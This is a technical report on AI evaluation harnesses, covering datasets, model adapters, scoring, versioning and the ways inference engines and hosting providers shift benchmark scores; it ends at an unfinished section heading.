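# The components of an AI evaluation harness: dataset, model adapter, solver, runner, scorer and logger

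## What an evaluation harness does and what its parts are

An evaluation harness is software that gives an AI model a fixed set of tasks, grades its outputs and records the run so that other people can check or repeat it. AI companies use harnesses to test models before release, academics to compare models, and government institutes to look for dangerous abilities. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a harness supplies instructions and tools, runs many tasks at once, records each step, grades the outputs and adds up the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, calls such software an "evaluation framework".

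An evaluation harness usually tests a language model, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) describes as a box that takes in text and generates text. The input text is called the prompt. The model handles text as tokens, chunks that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software running it picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. This choice is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The model has no memory between calls, so anything it needs for a question has to be in the prompt.

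Most evaluators can't run the largest models on their own machines, so they send requests over the internet to a model API (application programming interface). This service accepts a prompt and settings in a required format, returns the model's reply, and usually charges by the token.

A benchmark is a fixed collection of problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers. A well-known example is GSM8K, which OpenAI's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* describes as about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems, each taking two to eight steps. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The task is to work out how much she earns a day, and the correct answer is $18.

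### Why a short script stops being enough

A programmer can test a model on GSM8K with about twenty lines of code. The script reads each question, sends it to the API, looks for the right number in the reply, and adds one to a counter if it finds it. This works well enough for a quick look at one model, although a script that only searches for "18" will also accept "$180".

A script becomes harder to manage as an evaluation grows. Another company's API expects requests in a different format, and another benchmark has multiple-choice answers that need different code to read them. The number of queries also grows. Liang and colleagues tested 30 models on 42 scenarios (their word for a use case with its data), which took 4,939 runs and 17.4 million queries. They paid $38,001 for commercial APIs and used about 19,500 GPU hours for the open models. At that scale, connections will drop, and losing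 results when a script crashes becomes expensive.

Making scores comparable is harder than handling a large volume of tests. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports several models' scores on the ARC Challenge, a benchmark of science questions, using two common prompt styles. In the "cloze" style, the prompt contains only the question, and the software checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation. In the other style, the prompt also lists the answers with letters, and the model has to pick a letter. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% in the cloze style and 72.4% with letters, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, roughly what guessing would give. Two programmers with correct scripts could therefore report a gap of either 9.9 or 46.5 points between the same two models, depending on the prompt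 style they chose.

Agents are even harder to evaluate with a script. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, for example running commands on a computer and reading the results before deciding what to do next. These commands should not run on the evaluator's own laptop, so agent evaluations need an isolated environment, called a sandbox. Reading the agent's reply is also not enough to judge whether it succeeded. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

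### One question through six components

This report divides a harness into six components: dataset, model adapter, solver, runner, scorer and logger. Janet's question passes through all of them, though not in that order.

The dataset component turns the stored problem into a sample, a record in a standard format. In EvalScope, an open-source framework, the sample for this problem has the target "18", the identifier 0 and, as metadata, the worked solution (16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, 9 × 2 = 18 dollars). The model should see neither the target nor the metadata. GSM8K's own files keep the worked solution and the final number in one field, so even this step involves a choice about how to extract the 18.

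The runner receives the samples and controls when each one starts, how many run at once, how long each may take and what happens after an error. For a single arithmetic question, it only has to start the sample, pass it to the solver and try again if the run fails.

The solver turns the sample into a final output, starting by writing the prompt. In Inspect Evals' *GSM8K*, part of a collection of ready-made evaluations for the Inspect framework, the solver instructs the model to reason step by step and finish with a line containing "ANSWER:" followed by the result. By default, ten worked examples accompany the prompt. EvalScope's prompt requires the final answer in a LaTeX box instead. EleutherAI's *Your First Task*, a tutorial for the lm-evaluation-harness, puts "Question:" before the problem and "Answer:" after it. A model may well do better with one of these prompts than with another, even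 on the same sample. The solver passes on the prompt along with settings such as the maximum length of the reply.

The model adapter receives input in the harness's standard form, whichever model is under test, and turns it into a request for that model. For an API, the request is a message in the provider's format, with the provider's names for the model and the settings. For a model on the evaluator's own machine, it is a sequence of tokens. An API's reply also comes in the provider's format, so the adapter extracts the raw output and returns it. In this example, the output is a few lines of working that end in "ANSWER: 18". The adapter can return only what the provider exposes, and Biderman and colleagues point out that many APIs do not expose log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to tokens). Many standard benchmarks need these, including those in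 the cloze style described above.

The raw output goes back to the solver, which has nothing more to do in this case and passes it to the scorer along with the target. The scorer extracts the 18 from the last line, compares it with the target and marks the answer correct. Once all the samples are marked, the scorer also combines the marks into the figure that people quote, such as the percentage correct.

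The EleutherAI tutorial shows how this step can go wrong. Its sample task file uses GSM8K's whole answer field as the target and requires an exact match, with no step that extracts the final number. That field contains the full worked solution, so a correct reply of "18" would get no credit. The file is only a teaching example, but a run with it would finish without an error message and report a score near zero for a model that can do the arithmetic.

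The logger collects what the other components produce and writes the log entry. According to *Log Files*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for Inspect, the record of each sample includes its input, output, target and score. The log also records the run's task, model, solvers, generation settings and token count, and whether the run succeeded or ended in an error. Anyone who doubts the score on Janet's question can open the entry and read what the model wrote.

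Replacing the question with an agent's task changes some of these components and barely affects the others. The introductory guide to *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, gives two short examples. One is a quiz of factual questions, where the solver calls the model once. The other is a capture-the-flag challenge, a security exercise in which the player searches a computer system for a hidden string. Its solver is an agent with a command line and up to three attempts at an answer, so the adapter handles a request for every turn of the agent's loop, and each sample needs a sandbox. The dataset still supplies inputs and targets, and the scorer only checks whether the agent's submitted answer contains the hidden string. The code for the whole task is hardly longer than the code for the quiz.

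### Two meanings of "harness"

People who build agents use "harness" differently, to mean the program that turns a model into an agent by processing inputs, managing tool calls and returning results. Anthropic calls this an "agent harness" or scaffold, and distinguishes it from an evaluation harness, which runs the tests. Anthropic's coding product Claude Code is an agent harness and does no grading.

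People use "harness" and "scaffold" in different ways. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of a question that one of its writers posted after ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where everyone seemed to explain the two words differently. In the broad use that Hugging Face describes, the harness is everything in an agent except the model. In a narrower use, scaffolding means the instructions, tool descriptions and management of the model's memory, and the harness is only the loop that calls the model, carries out its tool calls and determines when to stop.

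In this report, "scaffold" means the program that makes a model an agent, whatever its makers call it, and "harness" means only the software that evaluates. The scaffold is part of the solver, one of the harness's six parts. Anthropic notes that a test of an agent is a test of the scaffold and the model working together. If an agent solves 60% of a benchmark, that score is a result for the pair, and the same model may score differently in another scaffold.

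"Task" causes a similar but less serious confusion. Anthropic uses it for a single test item, while Inspect and the lm-evaluation-harness use it for the definition of a whole evaluation, which combines a dataset with a way of asking and a way of scoring. This report uses the second meaning.

### Where the main frameworks came from

The lm-evaluation-harness is the oldest of the three frameworks discussed most often here; Liang and colleagues cite a 2021 version. It was built by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, whose *Evaluating LLMs* explains that small implementation details often determined scores and that papers often left out the code needed to repeat them. The library therefore puts every model through the same inputs and the same code. It later ran the scoring for Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Stanford's HELM, the project that Liang and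 colleagues describe, followed in November 2022 and aimed for broad coverage. Earlier work had tested the average model on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. HELM raised the figure to 96.0% under uniform conditions, and measured qualities such as calibration, robustness and toxicity alongside accuracy. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, released Inspect on 10 May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) says it was intended for start-ups, academics, AI developers and other governments to test models' knowledge, reasoning and autonomous capabilities. The institute now develops Inspect with a partner, Meridian Labs, and offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

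These origins led to different attitudes to the choice of benchmarks. Biderman and colleagues call the lm-evaluation-harness an "orchestration" library, meant to run any benchmark on any model reliably and reproducibly, and they let users decide which benchmarks matter. They contrast it with libraries that prescribe particular benchmarks, such as HELM. They do hold firm views on how to run a given evaluation, and they chose a default configuration for each task. Users can change these defaults, but presumably most do not, so much of what the field reports depends on them.

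### The six parts as a description

A framework need not have these six parts, and the main frameworks do not match them exactly. EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* describes a pipeline with eight stages: dataset, task, instances, model, responses, filters, scorer and results. It has no solver, because the task defines the prompt, and the step that would extract "18" from a reply is a separate filter. Liang and colleagues describe evaluation in terms of scenarios, metrics and "adaptation", their word for the procedure that applies a general-purpose model to a particular scenario. An Inspect task combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer, and the user normally names the model only when starting the run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to build from distinct, interchangeable modules but does not specify which ones.

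These parts also overlap in places. Inspect's multiple-choice solver both formats the options and calls the model, and it has a companion scorer. A scorer that uses a grader model, which is a model that grades answers, needs its own model adapter to send requests. The score then depends on the grader as well as the model under test. Inspect's model-graded scorers use the model under test as the grader unless the user names another.

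## The dataset: samples, targets, identifiers and versions

The dataset component reads other people's records, often written years earlier for another purpose, and turns each one into a sample. Most of this work is renaming columns, but a mistake can change every score in a run, and later components are unlikely to catch it because they treat the sample's target as correct.

### From a stored record to a sample

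An Inspect sample needs only an input, which is either a string or a list of chat messages. The UK AI Security Institute's reference page, *inspect_ai.dataset*, lists the optional fields, which include answer choices, a target, an identifier and metadata. For agents, a sample can also include a sandbox specification, files to copy into the sandbox and a setup script to run there. The target can be a literal answer such as "18", or a description, for a grader model, of what a good answer contains.

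Inspect reads samples from CSV and JSON files and from the Hugging Face Hub, a site where researchers share datasets. A dataset on the Hub usually has several splits (typically train, validation and test), and some also have subsets, so the evaluator has to choose a split and, where there are subsets, a subset. In EleutherAI's tutorial, the example task for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, loads the "boolq" subset of a larger collection and enters the validation split in the field named "test_split". Anyone who repeats the evaluation on the split named "test" will use different questions.

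The next step is to map columns to fields. HellaSwag tests common sense about physical situations by giving a model the start of a description and four possible continuations. In UK AISI's *Tutorial*, a short function copies the record's "ctx" column to the input, "endings" to the choices and "activity_label" to the metadata. The function also converts the "label" column from 0 to A, 1 to B and so on, because HellaSwag stores the correct answer as a position counted from 0, while Inspect requires a capital letter. If a programmer assumed that the positions started at 1, every target would be one letter off, and a model that always chose correctly would score zero.

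The lm-evaluation-harness can use a position as the target. For the ARC science questions, EleutherAI's *Task Configuration* gives a mapping that finds the answer key in the question's own list of labels and uses its position as the target. Biderman and colleagues point out that almost every ARC question has four choices, but one has five. The mapping handles both cases, whereas code that assumes the letters A to D would either fail on the five-choice question or hide an option from the model.

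They give a similar example from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, where three problems lack the example tests that all the others have. A model gets less information about those three, and code that expects the tests needs a rule for when they are missing. The three problems can change a score by at most 1.8 percentage points, but that matters because people often advertise small gains on benchmarks of this size.

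Faults can also come from the framework. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) for Inspect lists a fix, released on 31 October, for blank choices that shifted the answer letters. Suppose the second of four choices is blank and drops out of the list. The third choice then becomes B while the target is still C, so the scorer marks the correct answer wrong. Inspect now rejects such records, which is inconvenient but much better than producing a wrong score that looks normal.

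### Identifiers and shuffling

Each sample needs an identifier that stays the same from run to run. An evaluator uses it to rerun one puzzling question or to compare two models' answers to the same question, and the runner can use it to recognise finished samples after a crash. If the data has no identifiers, Inspect numbers the samples from 1, according to UK AISI's *Datasets*. This works until the file changes. If the publisher deletes the tenth record, for example, every later question's number drops by one, and matching old results to new ones by number pairs different questions without warning.

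Question text is an unreliable identifier because two samples can have the same wording. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning in language models, found ten pairs of identically worded questions in the MedBullets benchmark, and four of the pairs also had identical choices. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*, written for contributors to Inspect Evals, recommends keeping the source's identifiers where they exist. Otherwise, it recommends generating predictable ones, for example from a category name and a number, that still refer to the same samples after a shuffle.

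Evaluators often shuffle a dataset before running only 50 or 100 samples from it, because the first 50 in the file may all be about one subject. The shuffle then determines which questions the model gets. To make the shuffle repeatable, they supply a seed, a number that fixes the output of the random number generator. The same seed gives the same order if the data and the shuffling code are also the same.

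A fix to Inspect on 6 October 2026 changed how its loading functions handle the "shuffle" setting. They now treat any integer as a seed, so "shuffle=0" shuffles the data with seed 0. Before the fix, "shuffle=0" presumably left the data in its original order, because Python treats 0 as false. Someone who ran the first 50 samples with that setting in September and again in November would probably have tested two different sets of questions, and nothing in the task's code would explain the difference.

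Shuffling the answer choices is a separate operation that reduces the effect of a model's preference for a particular letter on its score. If the correct choice moves from C to A, the target must also change to A. Without this update, a perfect model would score about 25% on four-choice questions, the same as guessing, because a random shuffle leaves the correct choice at its old letter only a quarter of the time. Inspect updates the target automatically, but it can't repair a choice such as "both A and B", which may no longer make sense in the new order. Evaluators should leave those questions unshuffled.

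### Pinning the data

To get the same samples again, an evaluator has to record the dataset's revision, subset and split, any seeds, and the version of the task. The revision is easy to forget, but publishers edit datasets on the Hub, and a task that names only the dataset loads the current revision. UK AISI advises specifying a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the files, and avoiding branch names such as "main", which point to a new state when the files change.

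Caching makes an unpinned dataset harder to notice. By default, Inspect downloads a Hub dataset once and then reuses the local copy. Two colleagues running identical code on the same day can therefore use different data if the dataset changed between their downloads. When the task names a revision, Inspect overrides this default and checks the dataset against the Hub before loading it.

In the lm-evaluation-harness, most of these choices go in the task's configuration file. EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference* lists fields for the dataset, subset and splits, and another that passes further settings, such as a revision, to Hugging Face's loading function. The file also includes a version number, which task authors should raise after any breaking change to the task.

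### Wrong answers in the answer key

Pinning a dataset also preserves its mistakes, and popular benchmarks contain a lot of them. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave every question to several leading models, then inspected by hand each question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong keys and removed badly written questions. About 5% of the GSM8K questions they checked had errors, as did up to 30% of those in the reading-comprehension benchmarks. One GSM8K problem starts with ten cattle stalls and later refers to "the twenty stalls". The percentages are lower bounds, because the method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the key.

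Label error rates vary widely between benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, cites earlier estimates of at least 3.3% on average across ten standard test sets, and 6.49% for MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Its own audit removed 6% of the questions in a version of MMLU in Arabic dialects. Rates can be much higher when labelling needs specialist skill. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examined two datasets for translating English into formal logic and found annotation errors in about 42% of the items. Correcting them raised leading models' accuracy by 11 to 23 percentage points.

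Checking by hand is slow, so Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for a way to rank questions by how suspicious they are. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions in seven benchmarks. For each question they fitted a formula from educational testing:

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

P is the probability that a model's answer matches the key, and θ is the model's ability. The question has difficulty b, and a measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The term c is related to the chance of matching the key by guessing. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The important term is d, the probability that an extremely strong model matches the key.

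Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. With d = 1, stronger models match the key more often, as they should. With d = 0, the formula becomes c · (1 − σ(a(θ − b))), and stronger models match the key less often. If d = 0 fits the answers better, the key is probably wrong. GPT-5.4 classified 95% of the keys for the 200 most suspicious questions as wrong, based on the judgements of several strong models, so the 95% partly measures how far models agree with one another.

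When Land and Bikel read the flagged questions, they also found errors that later benchmarks had copied unchanged from GSM8K and other sources. Correcting the original does not correct the copies, so the same question can have the right answer key in one benchmark and a wrong one in another.

Wrong answer keys seem to distort models' scores more than their ranking, at least when every model takes the same version of the test. For *From Small to Large*, Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 medical questions, and a second reviewer, told to defend the published keys, upheld 125 of its objections. Removing those 125 questions raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points, and the order changed only between two models that had been tied. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. They confirmed 668 as they stood, revised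 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The seven models in their results table gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points and kept their order, apart from one broken tie, though Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9.

### How a correction breaks old comparisons

Models are harder to compare when they are tested on different versions of a dataset. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory. They repaired 29, kept 20 unchanged and dropped one. The grading procedure stayed the same, so the change in scores comes from the data, apart from random variation between runs.

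| Model | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.5% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.5% | 78.1% |

GPT-5.6-Sol leads in both columns, but someone who compared its published 61.0% with a new run of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the corrected problems would conclude that Gemini was 17 points ahead.

The way auditors choose questions to review also affects the corrected score. For the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol was marked wrong, and they excluded the flawed ones. This cut the set from 202 questions to 116 and raised the model's score from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing 86 questions on which a model scores zero would raise 47.3% to about 82% whether or not they were flawed. The excluded questions may well have deserved removal, but flawed questions that the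 model "passed" stayed in. The CMT-Benchmark result is better evidence because the reviewers kept nearly all of the problems.

Inspect Evals uses version numbers to warn people about such changes. Under the scheme in UK AISI's *Task Versioning*, every task has a version like 3-A. Maintainers raise the number when a change could make results incomparable, such as new data, a different prompt or a bug fix that affects scores. They advance the letter when a change affects only how users call the task.

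UK AISI's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses MLE-Bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions, to illustrate how changes between versions can affect results. Version 3-A, of 19 February 2026, skipped a competition about identifying right whales because its data had become unavailable. A week later, version 4-B raised the time limit for each sample to six minutes. If an evaluator runs an old model on version 3 and a new one on version 4, some of any improvement may come from the extra time.

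To compare an old model with a new one after an evaluation has been updated, the evaluator can either rerun the old model on the new version or run the new model on the old version. Both cost money. The first is impossible if the provider has withdrawn the old model, and the second brings back any faults the update fixed. UK AISI's *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* treats two results as comparable when their logs show the same version number. Matching version numbers aren't always enough, because two runs of the same version can still use different seeds or numbers of samples.

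### Keeping a large collection correct

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of maintaining Inspect Evals, a repository that then had just over 70 evaluations. Volunteers wrote many of them in five-week groups, with one project manager for every five to ten engineers. Each volunteer first wrote a plan for the benchmark, and pairs then checked each other's work on part of the data. Automated tests checked the code, including whether datasets on Hugging Face still loaded. People also read the logs to confirm that a leading model or a human could complete the samples.

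The main check was whether leading models scored within 5% of their published results. They often didn't, usually because details such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, were unpublished. Some of the original code was also buggy, and in those cases a close match may only show that the new version has the same bug.

Cost limited these checks too. Contributors were supposed to use the whole dataset where possible, but often settled for a random subset, spending at most $100 or covering 10–20% of the data. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss rare but important cases. For example, a random 20% of ARC would leave out its five-choice question four times in five. Even if the subset included it, one wrongly handled question would change the score too little to exceed a 5% tolerance. A cheaper safeguard is to run the mapping code over every record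 and check that each target matches one of the choices, which requires no model calls.

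## The model adapter: turning one request into calls to different models

The model adapter translates the harness's standard requests into the form each model needs. If a question reaches the model in the wrong form, the score can be misleading even when the sample's target is correct. If the task doesn't specify a setting, the adapter or the software behind it supplies a default, and a single default can change a score by more than ten points.

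### Three requests

Adapters in the lm-evaluation-harness handle three requests. lm-evaluation-harness' *LM Base Class*, the reference page for people who write new adapters, defines them as follows.

| Request | What the adapter receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| loglikelihood | A context and a continuation | The log-likelihood of the continuation, and whether the model would write it if it always chose the most probable token |
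| loglikelihood_rolling | A whole text, with an empty context | The log-likelihood of the text |
| generate_until | A context and generation settings | The text that the model writes |

The model writes something only for generate_until. For loglikelihood, the harness supplies both pieces of text, and the adapter works out how probable the continuation is after the context. If x is the context and y₁ to yₘ are the continuation's tokens, the log-likelihood is a sum with one term for each token:

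log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the first and 0.2 to the second given the first. The log-likelihood of the answer is −0.69 − 1.61 = −2.30, which is the natural logarithm of 0.1. For a question with four options, the harness sends four of these requests, and the scorer compares the results.

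Evaluators use the rolling request to calculate perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. Many texts are longer than the model can process at once, so the adapter splits them. The documentation's example has ten tokens, numbered 0 to 9, and a model with a maximum context of four. The adapter puts a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front, because the model needs some input before it can predict token 0, and then makes three passes.

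| Pass | Tokens the model reads | Tokens the adapter scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BOS, 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 3 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 8, 9 |

Every token gets exactly one score. The adapter goes back to token 5 for the third pass, which gives token 8 three tokens of context and token 9 four. If the pass started at token 7, token 8 would have only one token of context. Token 4 still has only one, because the second pass starts at token 3. A longer context limit leaves fewer tokens with so little context, so changing the limit can change the perplexity for the same model and text.

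### Chat messages and hidden probabilities

In Inspect, the solver instead gives the adapter a list of chat messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant, and gets back the model's next message. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Inspect supports more than 20 providers as well as models on the user's own machine. A user can switch from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 by changing the model's name on the command line, without editing the task.

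Most commercial APIs accept chat messages, but many don't return log-probabilities, so they can't handle a loglikelihood request. For that request, the harness needs the probability of an answer it has supplied. An API that returns log-probabilities only for the tokens the model writes can't handle the request either, because the model might never write that answer.

This rules out perplexity tests and the standard form of multiple choice in the lm-evaluation-harness, which needs a log-likelihood for each option. For multiple choice, the harness's documentation describes a suffix, "@generate", that users can add to a task's name so that the model writes its answer instead. As with the two prompt styles for ARC, the result is a different test, so a written-answer score for a closed model shouldn't go in the same column as a log-likelihood score for an open one.

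### From messages to tokens

Small differences in the text can produce different tokens. Many tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) join a word to the space before it, so " world" is a single token. The lm-evaluation-harness therefore puts the space in the continuation, as in the context "hello" followed by the continuation " world". If the context ends with the space instead, the model may have to predict "world" after a separate space token, a sequence that is rare in normal text. The answer then gets a lower probability for a reason unrelated to its content.

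An extra BOS token can do more damage. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models in several inference engines, the programs that load a model's weights and generate text. They prepared the full prompts themselves and configured one engine, Ollama, not to change them. Ollama still added a BOS token at the front, so some prompts presumably began with two. When they removed the added token, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 8.3 points.

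A chat model also needs its chat template, the markup that shows where each message starts and who wrote it. Users of the lm-evaluation-harness choose whether to apply one. If they don't, a chat model gets text without this markup, and the harness prints a warning. Otherwise, the adapter normally uses the template that comes with the model's tokenizer. For older tokenizers without a template, it uses a generic one and prints a warning that this is "very error-prone", because developers often trained the model with a different template. When the adapter calls the model through an API and has no tokenizer, the provider applies the template, and the evaluator can't see how.

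vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the blog of a popular inference engine, shows how badly this can go. Its author sent 4,000 requests to Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to test whether it called tools correctly. Moonshot's own API produced 1,286 valid tool calls. The same model on vLLM produced 218.

The author traced the gap to three faults, all outside the model's weights:

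- A chat prompt should end with a marker that opens the model's turn. As a security precaution, vLLM passed on only the options that the tokenizer's template function declared by name, and Kimi's function accepted this one without declaring it. vLLM dropped the option without an error, and the model often continued the conversation as plain text.
- vLLM converted empty messages into lists, and the template then printed the list's code into the prompt.
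- The code that reads tool calls expected identifiers such as "functions.search:2". When the model wrote "search:2", the code crashed and discarded the call.

After Moonshot updated the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007, but 318 were still invalid. The author found that the model sometimes called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's API prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can generate. That safeguard partly explains the API's clean record, and people who download the weights don't get it.

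### Settings for the reply

With generate_until, the task can specify stop sequences, strings at which the reply ends. They matter most for models without chat training, which tend to keep writing after the answer. If the prompt has the form "Question: … Answer:", such a model may answer and then write a new question, and a scorer that takes the last number would take the wrong one. Stopping at "Question:" prevents this. Stopping at the first blank line would also work for short answers, but it would cut off a model that reasons for several paragraphs before answering.

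A cap on reply length can also cut a reply off before it reaches the answer. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* gives examples from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B needs a limit above 32,000 tokens to be tested properly, but several companies that host it set lower limits. Some hosts accepted a request with a higher limit and cut the reply off anyway. Most APIs report why a reply ended, and a good adapter passes this on, because otherwise a truncated reply gets the same mark as a wrong answer.

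Default temperatures differ between evaluation libraries. Epoch AI lists 0 for API models in the lm-evaluation-harness, 0.5 in OpenAI's simple-evals and 1.0 in OpenAI's script for gpt-oss. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, the model's average score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that these settings don't matter, since GPQA Diamond's 198 questions are too few to reliably detect a difference of a few points.

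Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, is harder to standardise because models accept different values. According to UK AISI's changelog for Inspect, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none" but GPT-6 Astra does not, and users cannot turn off thinking in Claude Opus 5.5. For Amazon Nova models that don't support the setting, Inspect now ignores it and prints a warning. The correct setting can also fail to reach the provider. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct effort level, and the model performed the same at all three levels.

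Some providers offer more than one API for the same model, and the choice can also affect scores. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's report that using its Responses API instead of the older Chat Completions format raised scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. MiniMax, another developer, reports a gap of 23 percentage points between its own API and the Chat Completions format on tau-bench, where an agent deals with a simulated user. A likely reason is that some formats lose the model's earlier reasoning between turns. This would hurt an agent much more than a model that answers a single question.

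An adapter can also mix up requests. Until a fix on 6 October 2026, Inspect could run concurrent requests to local Hugging Face models with the first request's model and settings, even when later requests specified others. This probably happened because adapters for local models often group requests to use the hardware efficiently. In a run that compared two models side by side, some of the second model's answers could have come from the first, which would have moved the two scores closer together.

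### Changes on the provider's side

The adapter sends a model name, but the provider decides which model runs under that name. According to UK AISI's changelog, DeepSeek has retired the name "deepseek-v4-flash" and now serves the newer V4.1 Flash to anyone who requests the old name. An evaluator who repeats an old run with that name gets answers from a different model without seeing an error.

In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) therefore define a hosted model by its name together with its provider, API behaviour, context limit and time of measurement, among other properties. They work for a company that compares such services and routes requests to them, and they did not measure answer quality. For hosted models, Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the provider, the exact model identifier, the date, every API setting and any "system fingerprint",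 a code that some providers return to identify the current version of their system. They also advise repeating important evaluations, since a provider can change hidden parts of the service without telling users.

### The same open model in different places

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it, and evaluators can measure how much the surrounding software changes its score. Pape and colleagues did this under controlled conditions. They compared five inference engines with Hugging Face's transformers library, using five models and four benchmarks. The weights, prompts and graphics processor (GPU) stayed the same, the temperature was zero, and each engine handled one request at a time. These are the results for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model:

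| Engine | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.5% | 33.3% |
| llama.cpp | 78.2% | 31.8% |
| LMDeploy | 73.5% | 35.9% |
| Ollama | 61.9% | 27.3% |
| SGLang | 78.2% | 31.3% |
| vLLM | 78.3% | 33.8% |

The 16.6-point spread on GSM8K comes largely from Ollama's defaults. Besides adding the extra BOS token, Ollama applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less probable. The penalty is poorly suited to arithmetic, where the working has to repeat numbers. Turning it off raised the model's score by 11.7 points.

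Smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues had aligned the prompts and defaults. Most of the engines use prefix caching, which stores the computation for the start of a prompt so that later requests can reuse it. Turning it off raised this model's GPQA Diamond score by 3.5 points (seven of the 198 questions) in Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 points in llama.cpp. None of the optimisations tested consistently raised or lowered scores.

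The models' ranking matched the reference in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. That is only mildly reassuring, because most of the models' scores were far apart to begin with. Two models with close scores on GPQA Diamond swapped places under LMDeploy. Of 2,257 recent papers that ran open models locally and offered no code, only 36% named the engine, so readers often can't tell which one was used.

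Commercial hosts add their own hardware, limits and faults. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, four times each, and found differences between hosts for every model. Its test of GLM-4.6 covered 15 hosts, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some hosts returned empty or truncated replies, and others refused requests because of rate limits. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them wrong, which it doesn't normally do for its published scores. The comparison therefore measures how reliable a host is as well as how accurately it runs the model. Hosts did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new, than with the established Qwen3, so host problems probably affect evaluators most when they test a model in its first weeks.

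*Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 services running gpt-oss-120B. The best and worst differed by 4.8 points on a composite of several benchmarks and by 9.5 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The composite is probably the better guide, because AIME has only 30 questions. A gap of 9.5 points is about three questions, and the highest and lowest of 19 scores would differ somewhat by chance even if every service were identical.

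You can't tell from scores alone why a host differs. *DiFR* (2025) used a more direct check, sending the same 2,000 prompts at temperature zero to five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B and measuring how far each host's output, about 500,000 tokens, departed from what the researchers' own copy of the model would produce. The departures varied substantially between hosts, and Groq's was small. A large departure might mean that a host had quantized the model heavily (stored its numbers with fewer bits to save memory), but it could also come from a harmless difference in the chat template.

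Developers have started to check hosts themselves. The tests in Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* include tool calls and long mathematical answers, because short benchmarks can miss the damage from quantization. An evaluator can also check a new host by reproducing a known score on it before running other tests.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same reply

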